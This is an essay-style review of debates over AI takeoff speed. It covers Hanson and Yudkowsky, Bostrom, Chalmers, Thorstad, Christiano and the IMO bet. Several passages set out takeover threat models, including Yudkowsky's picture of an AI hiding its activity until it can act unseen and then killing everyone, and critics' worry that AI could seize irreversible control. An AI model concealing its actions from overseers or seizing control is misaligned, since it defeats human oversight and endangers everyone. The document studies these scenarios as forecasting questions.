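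In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw this as strong support for his view, because the program played better without centuries of human knowledge. Hanson thought it was only weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing against itself.

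Language models, which are much more general, learned first from a huge amount of human writing, much as Hanson's emphasis on knowledge would suggest. But the underlying network, the transformer, has a simple design, and developers have since improved the models by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. A few good ideas mattered a great deal, and so did the accumulated text, the computing power and hundreds of small refinements.

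Hanson was wrong about how AI would get its knowledge. He admired Lenat's later project, Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky replied that storing English statements was not the same as knowing things, and that Cyc would not frighten him even on a computer as big as the Moon. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little knowledge, or the wrong kind. The leading systems of 2026 learned from raw text and do not need Cyc.

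Yudkowsky also did better on generality. He argued in the debate that nobody could build an AI to replace a human in biology research alone, because a system able to do that job could learn many others. A single modern language model can write code, translate and answer questions about biology. Hanson is less clearly wrong here than about Cyc, because it was Yudkowsky who attributed to him a future of many specialised AIs, none more competent overall than a person, and Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood him.

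Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether improvements would spread from one AI project to another. Yudkowsky pointed out that projects in 2008 used such different designs that they could hardly exchange anything. He thought that even two AIs with the same code would form their own concepts and so store their thoughts in what amounted to different languages. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they had for most technologies. The designs have since converged, mostly on the transformer, and an improvement to it can now help with speech, images and text.

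Transferring what a model has learned is harder. Engineers can merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but this works best when both began as copies of the same model. Developers can also train one model on another's answers. They still train most new models largely from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. However, methods and staff move between companies, and so far no single project has left the others far behind.

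Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain, while designed AI has advanced rapidly. In 2008 Hanson estimated that emulation would take about two to six decades, so even his earliest date, about 2028, is still to come. He described his disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether emulation or designed AI would come first as modest, so losing it should count against him less than losing a confident bet would.

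The debate's central question remains open. Yudkowsky's view is easier to test than most because he wrote down some of the outcomes that would count against it. He allowed that programmers with only partial insight might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, if it already used huge amounts of hardware and could not improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would be a hit against him "to some degree". AI progress since 2012 has looked much like this scenario.

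Yudkowsky ruled out a longer version of the same scenario, in which programmers keep pushing the AI past the level of a very smart human and its ability keeps rising smoothly, with no explosion. By late 2026 the best models outperformed most experts at some intellectual tasks, still needed supervision at others, and did some of the work of developing their successors. Yudkowsky will have been wrong by his own test if models surpass people at nearly all intellectual work while progress remains steady. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to one model suddenly pulling away, and he will have been wrong about that if it happens.

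### The verdicts

When the book came out, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) recommended it warmly and said he did not know who was right. A writer at the economics site Econlib agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all.

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor reviewed the book's predictions and put Hanson slightly ahead, based on whose view would have left a believer less surprised by the following fifteen years. The reviewer judged that Yudkowsky won clearly on Cyc and narrowly on emulation, while Hanson won on the sharing of knowledge, the sharing of methods and the importance of computing power. The reviewer thought neither could claim victory on the value of human knowledge or the simplicity of AI designs, and said that someone who gave enough weight to Cyc might call the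 result a draw.

Some readers disagreed with these scores. One gave Yudkowsky the point on sharing, because companies mostly retrain their systems without reusing the old ones. Another argued that Hanson's fondness for Cyc showed that he expected intelligence to need separate engineering for each skill. Someone who believed this would have been very surprised when a single network became good at many things as its developers made it larger. A third thought Yudkowsky's arguments held up despite his mistakes, while Hanson's position was hard to defend at all. The original predictions were probably too vague to score precisely, since people who know the outcome still disagree about who predicted it.

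In a later discussion with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", meaning further in his direction than he had argued, because GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had a simpler design and more general abilities than he had told Hanson to expect. He recalled arguing that people can design cars without a brain region devoted to car design. The 2023 reviewer could not find this example in the book, though Yudkowsky's argument about biology research is similar.

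His claim is fair about Hanson's specialised systems, but the same development also counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that general AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence. Developers got surprisingly general systems without one, by training large networks on a great deal of data. Because these systems became useful well before they could redesign themselves, companies and governments also had years to watch them improve. That does not rule out a later foom, but it makes it much less likely that an unknown team in a basement would take everyone by surprise.

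### Whether Yudkowsky softened his claim

By 2013 Yudkowsky had adopted some of Hanson's vocabulary. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the dispute as a question about the returns on investing intelligence in more intelligence, and is more careful than his early forecasts about when human-level AI will come. "I don't know which decade and you don't know either," he wrote. He acknowledged that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques and could not rule out a large agency building the first advanced AI with huge amounts of hardware. But he still expected better algorithms to matter more than computing power. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast.

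Yudkowsky allowed for a takeoff lasting years only ten days after he wrote of "weeks or hours" on 1 December 2008, so later talk of a slower takeoff is not necessarily a retreat. He said his core argument did not require a speed of one week and that a foom lasting two years "will still carry the weight". He had not withdrawn the shorter estimate, since he still thought the process would probably be fast if it happened at all. Critics who hold him to weeks are therefore describing what he thought likely, but his argument also allowed for the two years that his defenders cite.

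He later drew a similar distinction about where a takeoff would begin, saying that people should not mistake his caution in argument for a belief that AI must go far beyond human ability before it can foom. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2008, but it makes his view harder to test. A slow rise past human level would contradict what he thought likely, but not the weaker claim he was prepared to defend.

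The difference between weeks and two years matters a great deal. Hanson replied at the time that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

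## Nick Bostrom and the reception among philosophers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about takeoff in an academic journal ten years before Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on their blog. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills.

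Like Moravec, Bostrom started from the brain's computing power. His lower estimate was Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second. For the upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result down to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that powerful.

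Bostrom expected people to create the software by copying the brain's way of learning. He thought the cortex was a flexible general learner, because newborn ferrets deprived of normal hearing input had developed vision in the part of the brain that usually handles sound. If so, a few learning rules might account for most of human intelligence. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012.

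The hardware forecast was fairly accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by 2005, and supercomputers passed the upper one in the late 2010s. Neuroscientists had not worked out the brain's learning rules by 2012. Bostrom was right to favor machines that learn over hand-built databases such as Cyc, but he wrote that backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used it to train the far larger networks behind today's leading systems.

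Bostrom predicted that superintelligence would follow human-level AI before long. AIs would help build better AIs, investors would pay more for each improvement, and one machine could copy another's skills without repeating the training. Even with no new software, faster chips would make the AIs think faster. He didn't say how long this would take, but his example of chips doubling in speed every 18 months suggests years rather than days.

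Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper between 1998 and 2008. In 2000 he thought hardware was slightly ahead of schedule, and in 2005 he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In the 2008 postscript he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. He also wrote that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. This clarification is weaker evidence of his original view than a number written down in 1998 would be, but the original paper was already full of phrases like "not implausible". He probably never thought superintelligence by 2033 was more likely than not.

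### Takeoff in Superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group, summarises his categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A five-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, though other writers would call it gradual.

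He expressed the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next one. The equation gives predictions only when combined with assumptions about how the two quantities behave.

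Bostrom's worked example, which Thorstad (2024) criticises in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, supposes that before the crossover a constant human effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months. This can only happen if recalcitrance falls as ability rises, halving with each doubling. The AI then adds effort in proportion to its own ability. If A is ability as a multiple of its level at the crossover, where people and the AI contribute equally, then

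dA/dt = g·A·(1 + A)

Here g is the growth rate that people alone could sustain, the 1 in the bracket is their effort, and the A beside it is the AI's. After t months, A/(1 + A) = ½ × 2^(t/18), which gives these times:

| Ability, compared with the crossover | Months since the crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 12.2 |
| 16 times | 16.4 |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 |
| infinite | 18 |

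This is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's categories, although the last part would take days. The explosion comes mostly from the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed constant after the crossover, growth would be only exponential, and if recalcitrance rose in proportion to ability, growth would soon be close to linear.

According to Thorstad, Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. That range covers anything from minutes to years, so this is a much safer claim than a forecast of a takeoff in days. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance partly because a single software insight might be enough, and because an AI might quickly absorb a library of text or move to more computers. A member of the reading group, commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, found the case for faster over slower takeoffs "weak". They pointed out that spare computers and unread text can each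 give only a one-off boost, and thought that AI developers had probably used up both already.

### Whether Bostrom believed it

*Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) reproduces the preface, in which Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points "are probably wrong". He added that he had likely missed critically important considerations, that these might invalidate some or all of his conclusions, and that this was not false modesty.

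An author who gives each of a book's hundred claims an 80% chance of being right should expect about twenty to be wrong, but he can still believe the main one. Bostrom's remark about missing considerations applies to his main claim too, however. He also wrote that he had placed each "might" and "probably" with care, so "highly likely" presumably meant that he thought a takeoff within years was the most likely outcome once human-level AI existed. He believed this with reservations and didn't treat it as a mere curiosity. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes his comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", with little idea when it will go off.

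One of the book's forecasts can already be tested. Bostrom wrote that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would also have general human-level AI, or be "but a very short step" from it. *Book Review* (2026) judges this forecast to be far off, because computers can now mostly interpret ordinary language but have not reached general intelligence or sped up art and science. A defender could say that the models still understand less than an adult does, or that the step is under way, since models now do some of the work of developing their successors. But language models have been fluent for several years, and "very short" suggests something quicker.

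The AI researcher Yorick Wilks complained more generally that Bostrom declared AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes, whereas Joseph Weizenbaum had at least built his conversation program ELIZA before warning people about it. This is fair criticism of the takeoff chapter, because how recalcitrance changes is a question about how AI research responds to effort, and Bostrom answered it in his example with a rough appeal to Moore's law.

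### From danger to delay

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), his next book on the subject, Bostrom asked what people would live for once technology had solved their practical problems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked how soon people alive today should want superintelligence. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since without it everyone now alive will die within decades.

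In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much life superintelligence adds. If it added only 20 years, the same sum would put the limit at 33%. When Bostrom let safety improve with time, the model usually favoured a delay of at most a few years. He summed up the best strategy under many assumptions as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

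The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In his post of the paper, Bostrom warns that it leaves out other important factors, including the interests of future generations. In 2014 he had treated reducing existential risk, which threatens those generations most, as the principal moral priority from an impersonal point of view.

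The 2026 paper changes the emphasis but gives no new date or duration for takeoff. In a footnote, Bostrom allowed that superintelligence might come through continuous advances and explained that he modelled a single launch for simplicity. He did not present this as a change of mind. His advice to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence fits slower takeoffs better, because nobody could pause a transition that took minutes unless they had arranged in advance for the system to stop.

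### The 2009 panel

AI researchers had considered the intelligence explosion before Bostrom's book appeared. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the field's long-term future. According to the association's announcement, the panel was to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties about AI.

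Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The interim report doesn't give a probability or an argument against the feedback loop. Some panelists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, so the panel called it unlikely before its members had agreed on what the term meant. Still, the panelists knew the field, and Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists openly called its progress somewhat disappointing.

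In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, the panel's co-chair Bart Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This was a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it was little evidence of what would happen afterwards. More recent doubts about AI progress are also little evidence on that question. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a 2025 AAAI report in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They were judging one route to human-level AI, and someone who rejects that route can still expect a rapid takeoff by another.

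### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper after an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit in New York. He wanted to turn Good's argument into numbered premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they denied.

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His first premise was that there will be AI. He argued that the brain is a machine which people could in principle emulate, and that if blind evolution produced intelligence, designers should be able to produce it too. His second premise, that AI will lead to AI+, depends on people building AI by a method they can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce geniuses.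 Emulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Writing programs that learn is probably an extendible method.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledged that returns might diminish. In his example, a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. But the thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached, which takes about 48 generations if superintelligence means a hundred times human ability and each generation gains 10%.

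Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might decide not to build successors. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not stop the research, because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

Unlike Bostrom, David Chalmers did not base his dates on hardware, because he thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the odds of human-level AI by 2100 at better than even, but that estimate covers only the first premise of his argument, that such AI will be built. For the intelligence explosion itself he claimed only a prima facie case, which stands unless somebody defeats it.

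Chalmers named Bostrom, Hanson, Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as exceptions to the academic neglect of the subject. His own paper did much to reduce that neglect. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium on it, and Chalmers later replied to 26 contributions. In one of the critical contributions, Prinz (2013) objected that the argument proved too much, since by the same reasoning the singularity should already exist. He thought the possibility that humanity might end first was a more serious problem.

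### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad accepted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputed only the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass people's. He called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the working paper, Thorstad (2022), and "undersupported" in the abstract of the published version. He probably softened his wording more than his view, since he still wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

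Thorstad first argued that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows. Under a well-known 1960 model, world population would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The best reply is that ability could level off far above the human level, which would still produce superintelligence. Chalmers needs 48 good generations rather than infinitely many. But an advocate still has to show that growth would last that long. Thorstad pointed out that Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with only one comparison, between Turing and an average person.

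Thorstad's second reason was that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up Moore's law only by increasing their research effort eighteenfold. He concluded that Bostrom had misread this history, because effort had not been constant and recalcitrance had therefore been rising.

But the figures support Bostrom more than Thorstad acknowledged. At one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the last. If AIs did the research, and their effort doubled whenever chips doubled in power, each doubling would take 1.14/2, or 57%, as long as the one before. If we measure ability by chip power, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense (the effort needed for one more unit) had fallen enormously. Correcting Bostrom's assumption lowers the exponent k in the growth formula only from 2 to about 1.8, which still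 gives an explosion.

A forum post, *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, makes a similar reply using current trends. It estimates that the number of AI models people can run grows 25-fold each year, while human research capacity grows by about 5%. This comparison overstates AI's contribution, because a running model adds to research only to the extent that it can do a researcher's job.

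Thorstad had a better objection to measuring ability by chip power. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. An advocate can reply that research could speed up even if the AI systems doing it became no smarter, because twice the computing power can run twice as many of them. That reply holds only until the additional systems mostly duplicate one another's work.

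Thorstad also appealed to physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together risks overheating the chip. Chalmers had replied to this kind of objection in 2010. He accepted that physics sets limits but denied that human intelligence is anywhere near them. Physical limits on today's chips may slow one route to greater intelligence, but they don't establish where intelligence in general must stop.

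The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Better AI needs mines, factories and power stations as well as ideas, and Thorstad found it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against a takeoff of minutes or days that depends on new hardware. It is much weaker against a takeoff of years, because a tenfold speed-up would still fit two decades of progress into two years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force the world to make major decisions far faster than its institutions can handle, with little time for trial and error.

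## Paul Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

Unlike Thorstad, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought an intelligence explosion was very likely. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what the world would look like when the explosion began. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that weaker AI systems would transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligent one. Hanson had argued for shared economic growth ten years earlier, but he expected it to come from emulated brains. Christiano wrote that he accepted the central thesis of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him about takeoff.

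### How fast "slow" is

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected output to double over a complete eight-year period before it first doubles within two years. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow 19% a year, far faster than it ever has. On Bostrom's scale, Christiano's slow takeoff would usually count as moderate.

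A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example. Suppose AI can do any work people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays constant and AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Other growth rates give the following results.

| AI output grows each year by a factor of | AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of the economy over the previous four years | Christiano's label |
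|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% of human output | 2.9-fold | slow |
| 3 | 100% | just under 2-fold | borderline |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5-fold | fast |
| 10 | 12.5% | 1.1-fold | fast |

Ordinary growth in human output would make the borderline case count as slow. But in that case, AI's output would rise from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years, which most people would find extremely fast.

Christiano thought a fast takeoff was less likely than a slow one, but not far-fetched. By 2022 he gave fast takeoff a probability of about 30%, and he gave 10–20% to the more extreme sort of world that Yudkowsky imagined.

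Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this "disingenuous" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later than he does. Christiano meant that the effects would come sooner relative to superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was counting from the present.

### Why weaker systems should matter first

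Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He also argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would have almost as large an effect. He expected that AI would be able to make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year before it could make it grow by 100%, and that the gap between the two would probably last years rather than months or decades. He thought this kind of reasoning had a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

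If Christiano is right, governments and companies will see the change coming and will have weaker systems to test. If he is wrong, whoever builds the first very capable AI may do so in a world much like today's, and any safety methods will have to be ready in advance.

Yudkowsky disputed the second premise in comments he wrote while reading the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He said that having 95% of a technology often doesn't bring even 10% of its impact. He couldn't think of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that handled a tenth as many transactions.

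Yudkowsky also thought that useful AI might not show up in economic statistics, because regulators can keep self-driving cars, for example, off the roads for years after the technology works. He thought an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still wait until it could hide everything. He therefore expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone.

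Christiano replied that if output was the wrong measure, Yudkowsky should propose another, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or its scores on existing tests. Christiano was willing to predict gradual change in any of them. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't fix his definition of takeoff, because AI's abilities could rise smoothly for years while companies adopted it slowly, and the four-year doubling of output in that definition might never happen. Other critics objected that AI could take irreversible control before growth sped up, in which case output would be the wrong thing to watch.

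### Chimpanzees and people

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and humans. If a small change to the brain made people so much more capable, a small change to an AI might make it much more capable too.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so it could have missed simple changes that would have made them far more capable. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but few companies make that mistake.

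Yudkowsky granted that developers' aims would change the path somewhat, but he thought human evolution still showed that a few genetic changes can add a very wide range of abilities at once. AI developers might come across something similar before their weaker systems had spread through the economy.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divided the issue into two questions: whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Christiano's reply works only if both answers are yes. If no simple change was available to chimpanzees, our ancestors crossed a real threshold, and larger neural networks may cross one too.

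Alexander pointed out that even the gradual parts of human evolution were short compared with what came before. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, after animals had been evolving for about 500 million years. The same proportion of the history of AI since 1955 would be about one year. He called this comparison "very unlikely and forced", and it is hard to see why the two histories should follow the same proportions. In the end he thought Christiano had shown that the chimpanzee example deserved little weight.

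### Thresholds in self-improvement

Christiano gave a similar answer to the argument from recursive self-improvement. He wrote that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. In his 2021 chat with Yudkowsky, he said that when AI takes over its own improvement from people, it should at first improve at about the pace people had already reached.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't behave this way. He returned to his example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones but can grow without limit if the average is 1.001.

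But AI research doesn't die out when AI contributes too little, because people are also working on it. By the same arithmetic as Thorstad's bottleneck, research goes ten times as fast if AI does 90% of the work instantly, and a hundred times as fast if it does 99%. The speed doesn't jump at any threshold, so Christiano is right that the change can be continuous. However, the last few per cent add most of the speed, so takeoff could still be very fast if AI went from 90% to 99% in a month.

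*Foom and Doom 1*, a later defence of sudden takeoff, argues that a smooth takeoff requires something that lets AI do impressive things on the way to human level but keeps it from superintelligence for years, however hard people work on it. Supporters of smooth takeoff could answer that limited computing power and long experiments will hold AI back, for the reasons Toby Ord gives, but they can't easily show that these limits will last long enough.

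### Jumps in other technologies

Yudkowsky's other examples were single inventions. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, used mostly familiar techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played. Christiano thought that such jumps happen mainly where few people have been investing, and that they would become much rarer once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. Yudkowsky has also said that he did not foresee AlphaGo and lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

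AI Impacts, a research project, tried to find out how common these jumps are. It measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. According to Discover, the project offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, and one of its first was nuclear weapons, which it put at about 6,000 years of progress.

By April 2020 the project had looked at 37 technological trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that clearly caused a jump of more than a century's progress in at least one trend, and another five that clearly caused a jump of between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated the same month, also counted 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Transatlantic travel speed jumped by more than ten years' progress at least seven times, and by more than a hundred years' progress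 twice. But penicillin did not cause even a ten-year jump in the trend for American deaths from syphilis.

These counts can't be used to estimate the probability of a jump. AI Impacts (2019) said it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and had deliberately looked for technologies that jumped, so large jumps are probably heavily over-represented. A LessWrong contributor who surveyed 50 technologies guessed that about four of them would show a jump as large and clear as Grace's ten, and another thought this might be too many.

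Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. An invention that doubles a technology's performance equals about 70 years of progress if the technology improves by 1% a year, but only one year if its performance already doubles annually. AI has been improving quickly, so a jump equal to a century of progress would have to be enormous, and a much smaller one could still be dangerous.

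The study gives some support to both sides. Large jumps are uncommon enough that nobody should expect one in a given technology without a particular reason, but they do happen. Given these findings, Christiano's 30% probability of a fast takeoff is not obviously too low or too high.

### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky commented on the essay in a private chat on 14 September 2021, and afterwards he and Christiano debated there directly. They spent much of the debate looking for something to bet on. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable trend, including spending on AI and where its profits would come from. He thought Yudkowsky expected too many sudden breaks.

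Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano would both predict the next few years by extending current trends in a straight line, and that they disagreed about what happens when those trends end. He named three events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he thought the dangers of AI would reach a crisis before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky would win that bet only if the world ended first, and then he couldn't collect.

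In November Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students with six very hard problems. Christiano set out the terms of their bet the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the usual time limits. They bet credibility rather than money. Christiano, who had been at the 2008 Olympiad, looked up past problems and the scores needed for a medal, and gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and gave it at least 16%.

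Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually problem 6. He found a bronze or silver medal much less surprising, giving it about 20%, and said neither medal would count in Yudkowsky's favor.

### The gold medals

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's Olympiad. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Two days later Google announced an official gold-standard result. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Christiano later confirmed that the condition had been met.

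Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least 16% and Christiano at most 8%, so it favours Yudkowsky by at least

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

or two to one. This is one bit of evidence, since each bit doubles the odds. Someone who had trusted the two equally as forecasters should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of their trust and Christiano one-third, if this were all they had to go on. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

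Yudkowsky also considered gold unlikely, judging by the probability he gave, and some other forecasters had put the chance considerably higher. The result therefore does not make his forecast good in absolute terms.

The bet is also weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano wrote in advance that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extend, few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, and the results had little economic importance. He and Yudkowsky had looked for questions closer to their real disagreement but found none.

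But Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, so he would have considered it fairly strong evidence. He reasoned that a win would suggest that progress depended on the amount of engineering effort rather than on slow, steady improvement as models grew.

The outcome supports this less than he might have expected. A Google DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, and AI went from silver to gold while companies were investing heavily. That is faster than Christiano predicted, but it is not a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) also attributes the gold medals partly to luck. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved before.

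The medals are better evidence about timelines than about how smooth takeoff will be. Christiano had expected both slower progress and a smoother takeoff than Yudkowsky, and one reader remarked after the result that people tended to confuse the two.

### How opinion moved after 2018

In 2018 Christiano said he disagreed with much of the AI safety community. By early 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69% chance of a gradual takeoff as he defined it. But not all of these forecasters were safety researchers, and the evidence that researchers changed their minds is mostly indirect.

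The 2021 exchange had moved some people the other way, toward Yudkowsky's view. The Metaculus figure fell by about four points after it, and in a small survey of readers, the median answer rose from 5 to 7 on a scale where 9 meant strong agreement with Yudkowsky. Part of the change may be because Yudkowsky made most of the arguments in the published exchange, while Christiano was mainly trying to find a bet.

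The clearest sign of a shift is the way later researchers posed the question. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of the world's intellectual work to the point when it could do all of it. If human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave these rough probabilities:

| Length of takeoff | Probability |
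|---|---|
| under 3 months | about 10% |
| under 1 year | about 25% |
| under 3 years | about 50% |
| under 10 years | about 80% |

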